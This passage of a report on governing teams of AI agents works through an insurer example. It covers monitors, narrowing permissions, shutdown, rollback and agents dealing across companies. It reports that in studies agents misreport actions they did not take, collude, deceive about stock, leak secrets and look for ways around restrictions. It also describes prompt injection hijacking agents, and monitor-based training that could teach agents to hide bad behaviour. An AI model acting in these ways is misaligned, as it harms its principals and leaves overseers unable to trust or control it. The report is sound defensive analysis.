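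Reviewing one action at a time also misses harm that builds up over several steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files each new file draws on and assumes the new file contains everything its sources did. In the invoice example, it would connect the report to the forbidden rows. If the record is incomplete, the monitor reports "unknown" instead of "allowed". It found 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked both violations and unknown cases, one agent carried out an unsafe action in 5.0% of tests, down from 43.3%.

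Delegation also makes automated review harder. A sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so whatever the orchestrator asks for looks authorised. Anthropic's system therefore checks the task before the orchestrator hands it over, while it can still be compared with the user's request. The system checks again when the sub-agent finishes, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. If the second check finds a problem, the system adds a warning but still delivers the result, so the orchestrator has to act on the warning. The published miss rates do not separate these checks from the rest.

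Limits found in earlier experiments also apply here. A model that reviews agents can share their mistakes, as panels of AI judges did. The message-checking module that Xie and colleagues tested needed a reliable source to check claims against.

### Readable reasoning

Some automated reviewers also read the notes a model writes while it works through a problem. Reid and colleagues consider these notes one of the best available tools for understanding an agent's decisions, although the notes do not always match the strategy the agent follows. Models write them in ordinary language because they learned from human text, but further training to make agents more efficient or successful could move the notes away from ordinary language.

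*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

When several agents contribute to a decision, even readable notes may not explain it, because each agent's notes cover only its own part. The insurer can measure this by giving reviewers some completed claims and asking them to work out what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. If reviewers cannot do this when they have plenty of time, they will not manage it during an incident.

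If developers reward agents for good scores from a monitor that reads their notes, training may teach the agents to hide signs of bad behaviour, so Reid and colleagues recommend keeping such scores out of training. An insurer can follow this advice for agents it trains itself, but it depends on the vendor to do so for the underlying model. Checks on actions, such as Anthropic's, are useful partly because they still work when the notes are misleading.

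### Permissions and the confused deputy

Permissions can prevent harm even when no reviewer notices anything wrong, because the software refuses any action outside an agent's rights. This protection fails if an agent without a right can get the same result by asking an agent that has it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy using *R*, the set of all permitted pairs of a person or agent and a resource. The problem arises when

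(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

and the agent uses the resource for the user anyway. For example, an employee who may not see the salary database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it looks up the answer.

In a multi-agent system, one agent can pass a task to another without passing on the limits the user set. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user lets an orchestrator read an inbox and summarise the invoices. One email contains text that requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading, and the finance agent makes the payment with its own valid login. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but it cannot check whether the request went beyond what the user allowed.

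Authority should therefore narrow each time one agent delegates to another. A simple rule is

rights for the delegated task = requester's rights ∩ receiving agent's rights ∩ rights the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that only the rights found in every set are kept. In the invoice example, the requester has the right to read but not to pay, so the finance agent would refuse. Narrow rights also limit the damage if an attacker takes over a sub-agent, because a sub-agent that can open only one claim file can leak only that file. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that every step should be traceable to permission from a human. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at each sensitive action, because someone may withdraw permission during a long task.

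Ma and colleagues' test of a repaired workflow for record requests provides some evidence that this works. Instructions alone are a weaker safeguard. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite instructions to protect it.

People often loosen permissions that slow them down. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic suspends the broadest rules while automated review is on.

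Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result, as when several service agents together exceeded the compensation cap. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of a transfer of $4,800. One such transfer is ordinary, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. A permission check that considers each request separately cannot tell the difference. They propose allowing an action only when

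*S* ≥ *B* + ε

Here *S* estimates how reliably the agent will act correctly, *B* is a cautious estimate of the risk that cannot be seen from a single action, and ε is a safety margin. *B* rises when an agent's behaviour drifts from its usual pattern or when its recent actions resemble a known scheme. Marín and Chaudhary have built the software but leave measuring its performance to later work.

### Sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator

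When an orchestrator stops, the agents it started may keep running. If the insurer's assessment agent starts ten sub-agents to compare repair prices and an engineer then shuts down the assessment agent, the ten may continue unsupervised with their logins still active. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which stopping an agent also stops every agent it started.

The signal may fail to reach a sub-agent, so they also recommend that each one expire after a set time and that the platform cap the number of sub-agents and their use of outside services. Ten orphaned sub-agents, each limited to 60 calls a minute and running for up to 15 minutes, could make at most 9,000 calls. Shorter time limits reduce this number but may cut off legitimate work.

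A shutdown also has to cancel any tasks the agents have scheduled, because a recurring task like the one in the *Agents of Chaos* trial could restart work that an engineer thought had ended. Reid and colleagues give no figures on how often sub-agents keep running after their orchestrators stop, or on how reliably recursive shutdown works.

### Rollback

Shutdown prevents further actions but does not reverse the effects of earlier ones. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's information and its effects on the outside world. Software can always return the information to an earlier state by deleting later entries from the agent's history. Outside effects vary in how far they can be reversed. The insurer can delete a draft letter without a trace, but recovering a payment may require the customer's cooperation, and the insurer cannot take back an email the customer has read.

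Designers of agent systems have borrowed a method from databases. For each action, the system prepares a compensating action, such as a refund request for a payment. After a failure, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) points out that in existing systems people can inspect the recovery path only afterwards, and proposes working it out before anyone approves the action. A reviewer could then refuse an action that has no workable recovery path.

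Attempts at recovery can cause new errors. If the payment agent sends A$2,400 but never receives the bank's confirmation, trying again may pay the customer twice, so the agent should first check with the bank whether the payment went through. Wang and colleagues note that restoring an old checkpoint creates the same risk. An agent restored to its state before the payment has no record of it, so the system needs a separate log of outside effects that survives the rollback.

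Rollback is harder in a team because other agents may already have used the wrong information. Correcting the intake agent's history does not change the amount that the assessment agent has stored. Engineers also need to find where the error began, which is often hard.

There is very little evidence on how well these safeguards work. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required, and none included rollback across several agents.

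Anthropic classified only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible, which suggests that most mistakes could in principle be undone. But nearly half of the actions in the sample were in software engineering, where tools routinely keep earlier versions. The share of irreversible actions would probably be higher at an insurer, because its claims end in payments and letters to customers.

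### Testing the whole system

Agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. For example, the insurer's assessment agent might return every incomplete claim, while its intake agent resubmits every returned claim. Each rule works well when a person handles the other step, because that person would eventually phone the customer. Together, the two agents could pass a claim back and forth indefinitely.

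Testing the whole team could reveal this loop, but the number of possible situations grows quickly as agents are added. If each agent can be in ten relevant states, four agents have 10,000 possible combinations and eight have 100 million. Testers can therefore cover only a small part of the situations possible in a large system.

Results vary randomly between runs, so one successful run is weak evidence and each combination needs many. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. Testing each of the 10,000 combinations this thoroughly would take about three million runs.

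The system may also change after the tests. Agents respond to one another and to what they find in shared files, staff connect new agents, and vendors replace models. Reid and colleagues note that it can be hard even to decide what belongs to the system under test. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that agents built to be flexible might take, so people also have to supervise them while they run. Part of the work therefore falls back on human reviewers, whose limits the approval experiments have shown.

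Testing can still find many faults. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and narrow powers in an isolated environment, then adding more as confidence grows. Testers should corrupt messages, delay answers and disable sub-agents, and check whether the agents contain the fault, amplify it or recover from it.

Some companies' risk assessors will not approve a system whose possible actions they cannot list, so many agent projects never get past the trial stage. Reid and colleagues suggest that assessors could approve each plan instead, or let an agent build a track record as a new employee would. The second approach lacks the accountability that employment provides.

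### Evidence for each control

The ratings in this table apply to teams of agents that one organisation controls.

| Control | Failure addressed | Strength of evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Harmful actions that a person would recognise | Strong evidence of its limits, from several experiments and field data | Reviewers tire, and they miss hidden mistakes while feeling confident |
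| Triage, sampling and seeded errors | Oversight saturation | Moderate: sound arithmetic, but few trials with agent teams | Risky actions that the rules classify as safe, and errors unlike the seeded ones |
| Structured handoffs | Missing or ambiguous information | Moderate: failure analyses and engineers' experience | Wrong values in the right format |
| Automated review | Dangerous actions among many routine ones | Moderate: large tests on coding, mostly by a vendor | Misjudged consent, and errors that reviewer and agent share |
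| Readable reasoning | Decisions that nobody can reconstruct | Moderate, but the control itself is weakening | Notes that do not match the agent's actions |
| Permissions that narrow with delegation | Confused deputy, and damage from a hijacked agent | Moderate: clear mechanism and a small simulated trial | Permitted steps that add up to harm, and rules that users loosen |
| Recursive shutdown and time limits | Sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator | Weak: recommendations without measured results | Signals that fail, scheduled tasks and half-finished work |
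| Rollback | Damage already done | Weak: no reported success rates | Irreversible actions, and errors that other agents have already used |
| System-level testing | Failures that arise between agents | Moderate for finding faults, weak for ruling them out | Untested combinations, and changes after the test |

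## Assessments of agents that work across organisations

Suppose a building company's agent negotiates the price of a repair with an insurer's assessment agent. The insurer can test its own agent, limit its spending, read its trace and shut it down, but it can't do any of this to the builder's agent. It may not even know which model that agent runs on or whether a person supervises it. If the two agents settle on a price and the builder orders materials, the insurer can't undo the order by restoring its own files. It can reject messages or stop negotiating, but any change on the builder's side requires the builder's cooperation, a contract or a court.

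In the commercial negotiations that Reid and colleagues describe, agents still deal mostly with humans. Walmart's agents, for example, bargain with people at its suppliers. The evidence on dealings between two companies' agents therefore comes mainly from simulations and expert judgement.

### Three tiers of governance

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share.

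| Tier | Shared rules | Who can act | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Testing whole systems, approving agents with open-ended tasks, keeping reasoning readable, sharing failure data |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a contract or a platform's terms | Each organisation for its own agents, and the participants or the platform for what passes between them | Vendors' incompatible standards, and a lack of test environments that several firms can use together |
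| Open environment | None, apart from standards that some participants adopt voluntarily | Each organisation for its own agents, and collective bodies for the rest | Proof of identity, reputation systems that resist fake identities, halting failures across platforms, detecting concentrations of power among agents, keeping messages readable |

The insurer's four claims agents are under singular governance. The system comes under federated governance when a builder's agent negotiates under a standing contract, and enters an open environment when a stranger's agent files a claim through the public website. The tiers come from expert analysis of the literature, and Reid and colleagues do not estimate how often agents fail in each.

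They treat the tier as the deploying organisation's choice, but a company can also end up in an open environment by accident. Customers may start sending their own agents to a website the insurer built for people, and the insurer cannot reliably make those agents identify themselves. The builder's agent might also send a link, proposing to continue the negotiation on another service. If the insurer's agent follows it, the conversation leaves the channel the contract covers. The security company Zenity Labs has shown that hidden instructions can make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot. To prevent this, the insurer can let its agent connect only to services on an approved list.

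Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown agent in an open environment as untrusted, even if it seems cooperative. They cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which hidden deceivers try to pass as ordinary players. Agents playing deceivers won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Hostile content is also common on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to follow.

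A company can respond by limiting what its agent can do or by relying on voluntary standards to identify trustworthy agents. For an insurer, limiting the agent is more practical today because the services that would verify identities and reputations barely exist.

### A test of agents with private information

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Salesforce and four universities, provides the most direct evidence on agents that represent different principals. It covers more than 2,500 runs in 488 simulated scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents, shopping and contract negotiation. The agents ran on recent Claude, GPT and Grok models.

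Each agent worked in a separate computing environment, with documents, tools, logins and instructions that the others could not see. No agent could finish the task alone, but each could look up the others in a directory and message them. The researchers compared each agent's claims with a log of its actions. They also judged whether it had served its own principal, because a successful deal can still harm one side.

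From these runs they derived 20 failure modes:

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation (5) | An agent never contacts another that holds needed material; contacts it only if the task mentions that material; wrongly concludes that it lacks a capability; fails to use a reply; or changes a limit when delegating |
| Grounding and consistency (5) | An agent asks another to analyse the wrong material; files its result before a reply arrives; declares a document missing without asking its holder; files a record that contradicts the other side's; or leaves an action that nobody can trace to its authorisation |
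| Verification (4) | An agent never rechecks a claim; treats a report of evidence as the evidence; notices a contradiction but does not act on it; or has all the facts for a conclusion and fails to draw it |
| Conduct and fidelity (6) | An agent claims an action it did not take; reveals private information; follows a private instruction against the evidence; colludes; looks for a way around a restriction; or acts on authority that is not valid at the time |

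Seven of the 20, including contradictory records and collusion, have no counterpart in the Berkeley list of failures, which came from teams working for a single principal.

The researchers did not estimate how often each failure occurs and gave few counts. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements (42%) could have been better for at least one side without being worse for the other. Both sides had filed matching contracts, so a check for matching records would have found nothing wrong. As teams grew, agents also became more likely to file before receiving a reply.

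Most importantly, the researchers found no recorded run in which an agent reopened a source or queried it again to check another agent's factual claim, although agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. Private documents made some checks impossible, but agents also failed to act on contradictions they had already noticed. In one run, a shopping agent needed eight tents. The merchant's agent offered two and blamed a restocking delay, although the warehouse held 40. The shopping agent pointed out that a public dispatch record contradicted this account and asked for the stock figures. The merchant's agent refused, and the shopping agent gave up on the purchase.

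Checks worked better when the procedure required them. In one software scenario, an automated comparison rejected a faulty file, and the release went ahead only after a corrected version passed. The insurer could similarly require a builder's agent to submit supplier invoices with each quote and have software compare the totals.

The researchers relied on AI agents to label the runs and checked the most consequential labels by hand, so they may have missed some cases in which an agent did verify a claim. The principals shared a goal in 374 of the 488 scenarios, so there is less evidence about agents whose principals are opponents.

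### Misread fields and leaked data

Two companies can use the same form and still misunderstand each other. Suppose a builder's agent quotes for a repair by entering A$10,000 in a field called "amount", meaning the price before Australia's 10% sales tax. The insurer's agent reads it as the price including tax. Both agents accept the quote, and nobody notices the difference until an invoice for A$11,000 arrives. Over 5,000 such repairs a year, the differences would total A$5 million.

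Two firms might define the same field differently, which Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence. Their examples are "deadline" and "authorised". A structured handoff cannot prevent such differences, so the firms have to agree on what each field means, and their agents should restate the terms before committing. Reid and colleagues base this on their analysis of the problem and give no measured failure rate. The private-information study offers some support for restating terms. In one successful negotiation over cloud services, the two agents compared their terms line by line before filing. In a simulated security incident where one agent withheld evidence, the two sides filed contradictory accounts.

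Agents can also disclose confidential information in their messages. In a lease negotiation from the same study, the seller's agent had instructions not to disclose its lowest acceptable price of $350,000, but it included the figure in a message confirming the agreement. The deal passed every check on its outcome, but the buyer now had information that would be useful in any later negotiation.

The insurer's most valuable secret may be the customer's policy limit. A builder who learns that the policy covers burst pipes up to A$50,000 has a reason to quote more. An agent can also reveal a limit without stating it, for example by accepting every quote below A$20,000 and querying every higher one. Filters that examine one message at a time would miss this pattern.

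Once data reaches the other company, the insurer cannot retrieve it or control what that company's agent does with it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving the insurer's agent placeholders instead of sensitive details, such as a policy limit, so that it cannot leak them. Separate software then fills in only the details that the recipient may receive.

### Separate logs and binding commitments

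If a repair arranged by an insurer's agent and a builder's agent goes wrong, neither company has complete records. The insurer's log shows what its agent sent and received, but not how the builder's agent interpreted the messages, which is recorded in the builder's log. The two companies may also use different names for the same agent and transaction.

To join the records, the companies need a shared way to identify agents and a log that neither can alter unnoticed. Reid and colleagues also recommend that each company cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the company stands behind its record, but not that the record is true.

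Commitments create a different problem, because the other company may act on them before anyone notices a mistake. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation of several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. By the time the buyer notices, the supplier may have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors.

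The agent should check its authority again immediately before it commits. A cancellation period gives people more time to catch an error, but it works only if both sides wait for it to end before acting. If the insurer has 24 hours to cancel and the builder orders materials within one hour, the builder bears the loss if the insurer cancels. The companies must therefore either accept slower repairs or agree in advance who pays for a cancelled order.

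### Many agents reacting to one signal

Some failures are invisible to every company involved. Suppose 40,000 customers would each change insurers for some minimum saving, and these minimums are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. A rival that cuts its price by 2% attracts about 4,000 of them. If all 40,000 use shopping agents that switch for any saving of at least 2%, the same cut attracts all of them. Reid and colleagues describe how the rival might raise its price in response to the surge, which would send the agents to the next cheapest insurer and start the cycle again.

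The agents react alike because they follow similar rules and see the same prices, and a shared model could make their reactions even more similar. None of them has made an error, and they don't need to communicate to react this way.

The recorded examples involve older software. Reid and colleagues point to the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a temporary loss of about $1 trillion in US share value. They also cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In local markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms could not communicate directly. Language model agents have settled on similarly high prices in simulations. In the private-information study, buyers' agents colluded only when their instructions encouraged it. Given that encouragement, some models colluded in almost every market,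 while others consistently refused.

A marketplace can monitor all its participants together, and can delay transactions or suspend trading when prices move too quickly. An insurer that sees only its own customers leaving cannot tell whether they are deciding independently. Predicting whether shopping agents will become common enough to destabilise an insurance market requires judgement, because there are no conclusive figures.

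### What governments ask for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents add risks. The report places no duties on companies.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to someone accountable, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions. It also advises companies to specify in contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If a supplier won't provide enough information or control, the company should restrict the agent's access to sensitive data or look for an alternative. The drug company MSD, for example, confines agents built into outside software to that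 software's own ecosystem by default. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

Cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) are more cautious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which they wrote jointly, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Negotiating repairs commits money and involves customers' data, so it would be hard to fit within that advice. The insurer could follow it more easily if its agent only drafted offers for a person to send.

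The agencies also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. The measurements of correlated errors cast doubt on relying on agents alone for moderate stakes, unless each agent has separate evidence. The agencies further recommend analysing the whole system with the method Nancy Leveson developed for industrial accidents. This is sensible, but companies that share a system would have to analyse it together.

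The EU AI Act is the only one of these documents that is legally binding. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses, a category that includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not home insurance claims as such. Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the systems' logs and assign competent people to oversee them. Providers of such systems need written agreements with their component suppliers. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

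| Document | Force | Main requirement for the company | Provision for other companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Scientific assessment | None | Warning that interactions add risk |
| IMDA | Voluntary | Limit agents' powers and keep people accountable | Divide responsibilities by contract and demand disclosure |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Advisory | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Authenticate every exchange and share information about threats |
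| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed | Oversee high-risk systems and keep their logs | Written agreements between providers and component suppliers |

All the practical measures depend mainly on what each company does with its own agents and contracts. None of these documents creates a body that could test or stop a system spanning several companies.

### Gaps that no single party can close

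The most basic gap is the lack of proof of identity, because logs, reputations and liability all depend on knowing whose agent acted. On Moltbook, researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one for every 88. An owner could build up one agent's reputation by having their other agents praise it.

Technical standards for agent identity exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that made certificates for secure websites almost universal. They suggest that a government-funded standards body could do the same for agents, although none has taken on the task. An issuer would also need to cancel credentials quickly. Short expiry times help but are inconvenient for agents that run for months.

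Joint testing is difficult because a realistic test needs the builder's actual agent, and the builder may not want to reveal its bargaining strategy. The insurer can simulate the agent instead, but the simulation reflects the insurer's guesses about how that agent behaves. Even the actual agent might behave differently in a test than when real money is involved. The Five Eyes agencies warn that current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably.

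Companies also learn little from one another's failures. If a builder's agent tries the same manipulation on five insurers, each sees one strange request and may ignore it. Sharing such cases can harm a company's reputation and expose customers' data. Banks have tested a partial solution. In a 2025 trial run by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer records.

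Containing a failure that spreads through several platforms may require stopping all of them at once. Stock exchanges have rules for suspending trading, but nobody has the authority to suspend agents across unrelated marketplaces and tool directories. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear whether an operator who ordered such a halt would be legally protected from claims over the interruption.

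Liability is hardest to assign when no single error caused the harm, as when thousands of agents from hundreds of companies each act reasonably but together disrupt a market. A contract can divide the cost of a failed repair between the insurer and the builder, but it cannot easily divide the cost of such a disruption among hundreds of companies.

### The case for relying on contracts and existing law

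Companies have always dealt with counterparts whose inner workings they cannot see. An insurer doesn't know how a builder's staff arrive at a quote, so it relies on contracts, inspections and the threat of taking its business elsewhere. Similarly, no single country controls the whole journey of an international flight, and flights between countries rely on a common framework.

Courts can also apply existing law to automated systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice that its chatbot had given a passenger, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that a cryptocurrency exchange had breached its contract by reversing trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. New laws could therefore add cost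 and uncertainty while addressing only problems that courts can already handle.

This argument is persuasive for the insurer and its regular builders, because they know one another and their possible losses are mostly financial. Their contract could make an agent's acceptance binding only below A$5,000, define every field in a quote and specify which records count as evidence in a dispute. The contract would also reduce the uncertainty that language models add. In the Singapore case, the judges looked at what the programmers knew, because the programs followed fixed rules. A language model can respond differently to the same message, so its developer's knowledge is a weaker guide to what a deal meant.

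The argument is much weaker for strangers and for people outside the contract. An insurer can't sue an agent's owner if it can't find out who that is, and agents can repeat a mistake thousands of times long before a lawsuit ends. Companies whose pricing agents settle on high prices may have no reason to complain, because they earn more. Their customers pay those prices and may struggle to prove that anyone broke the law without evidence of an agreement between the companies.
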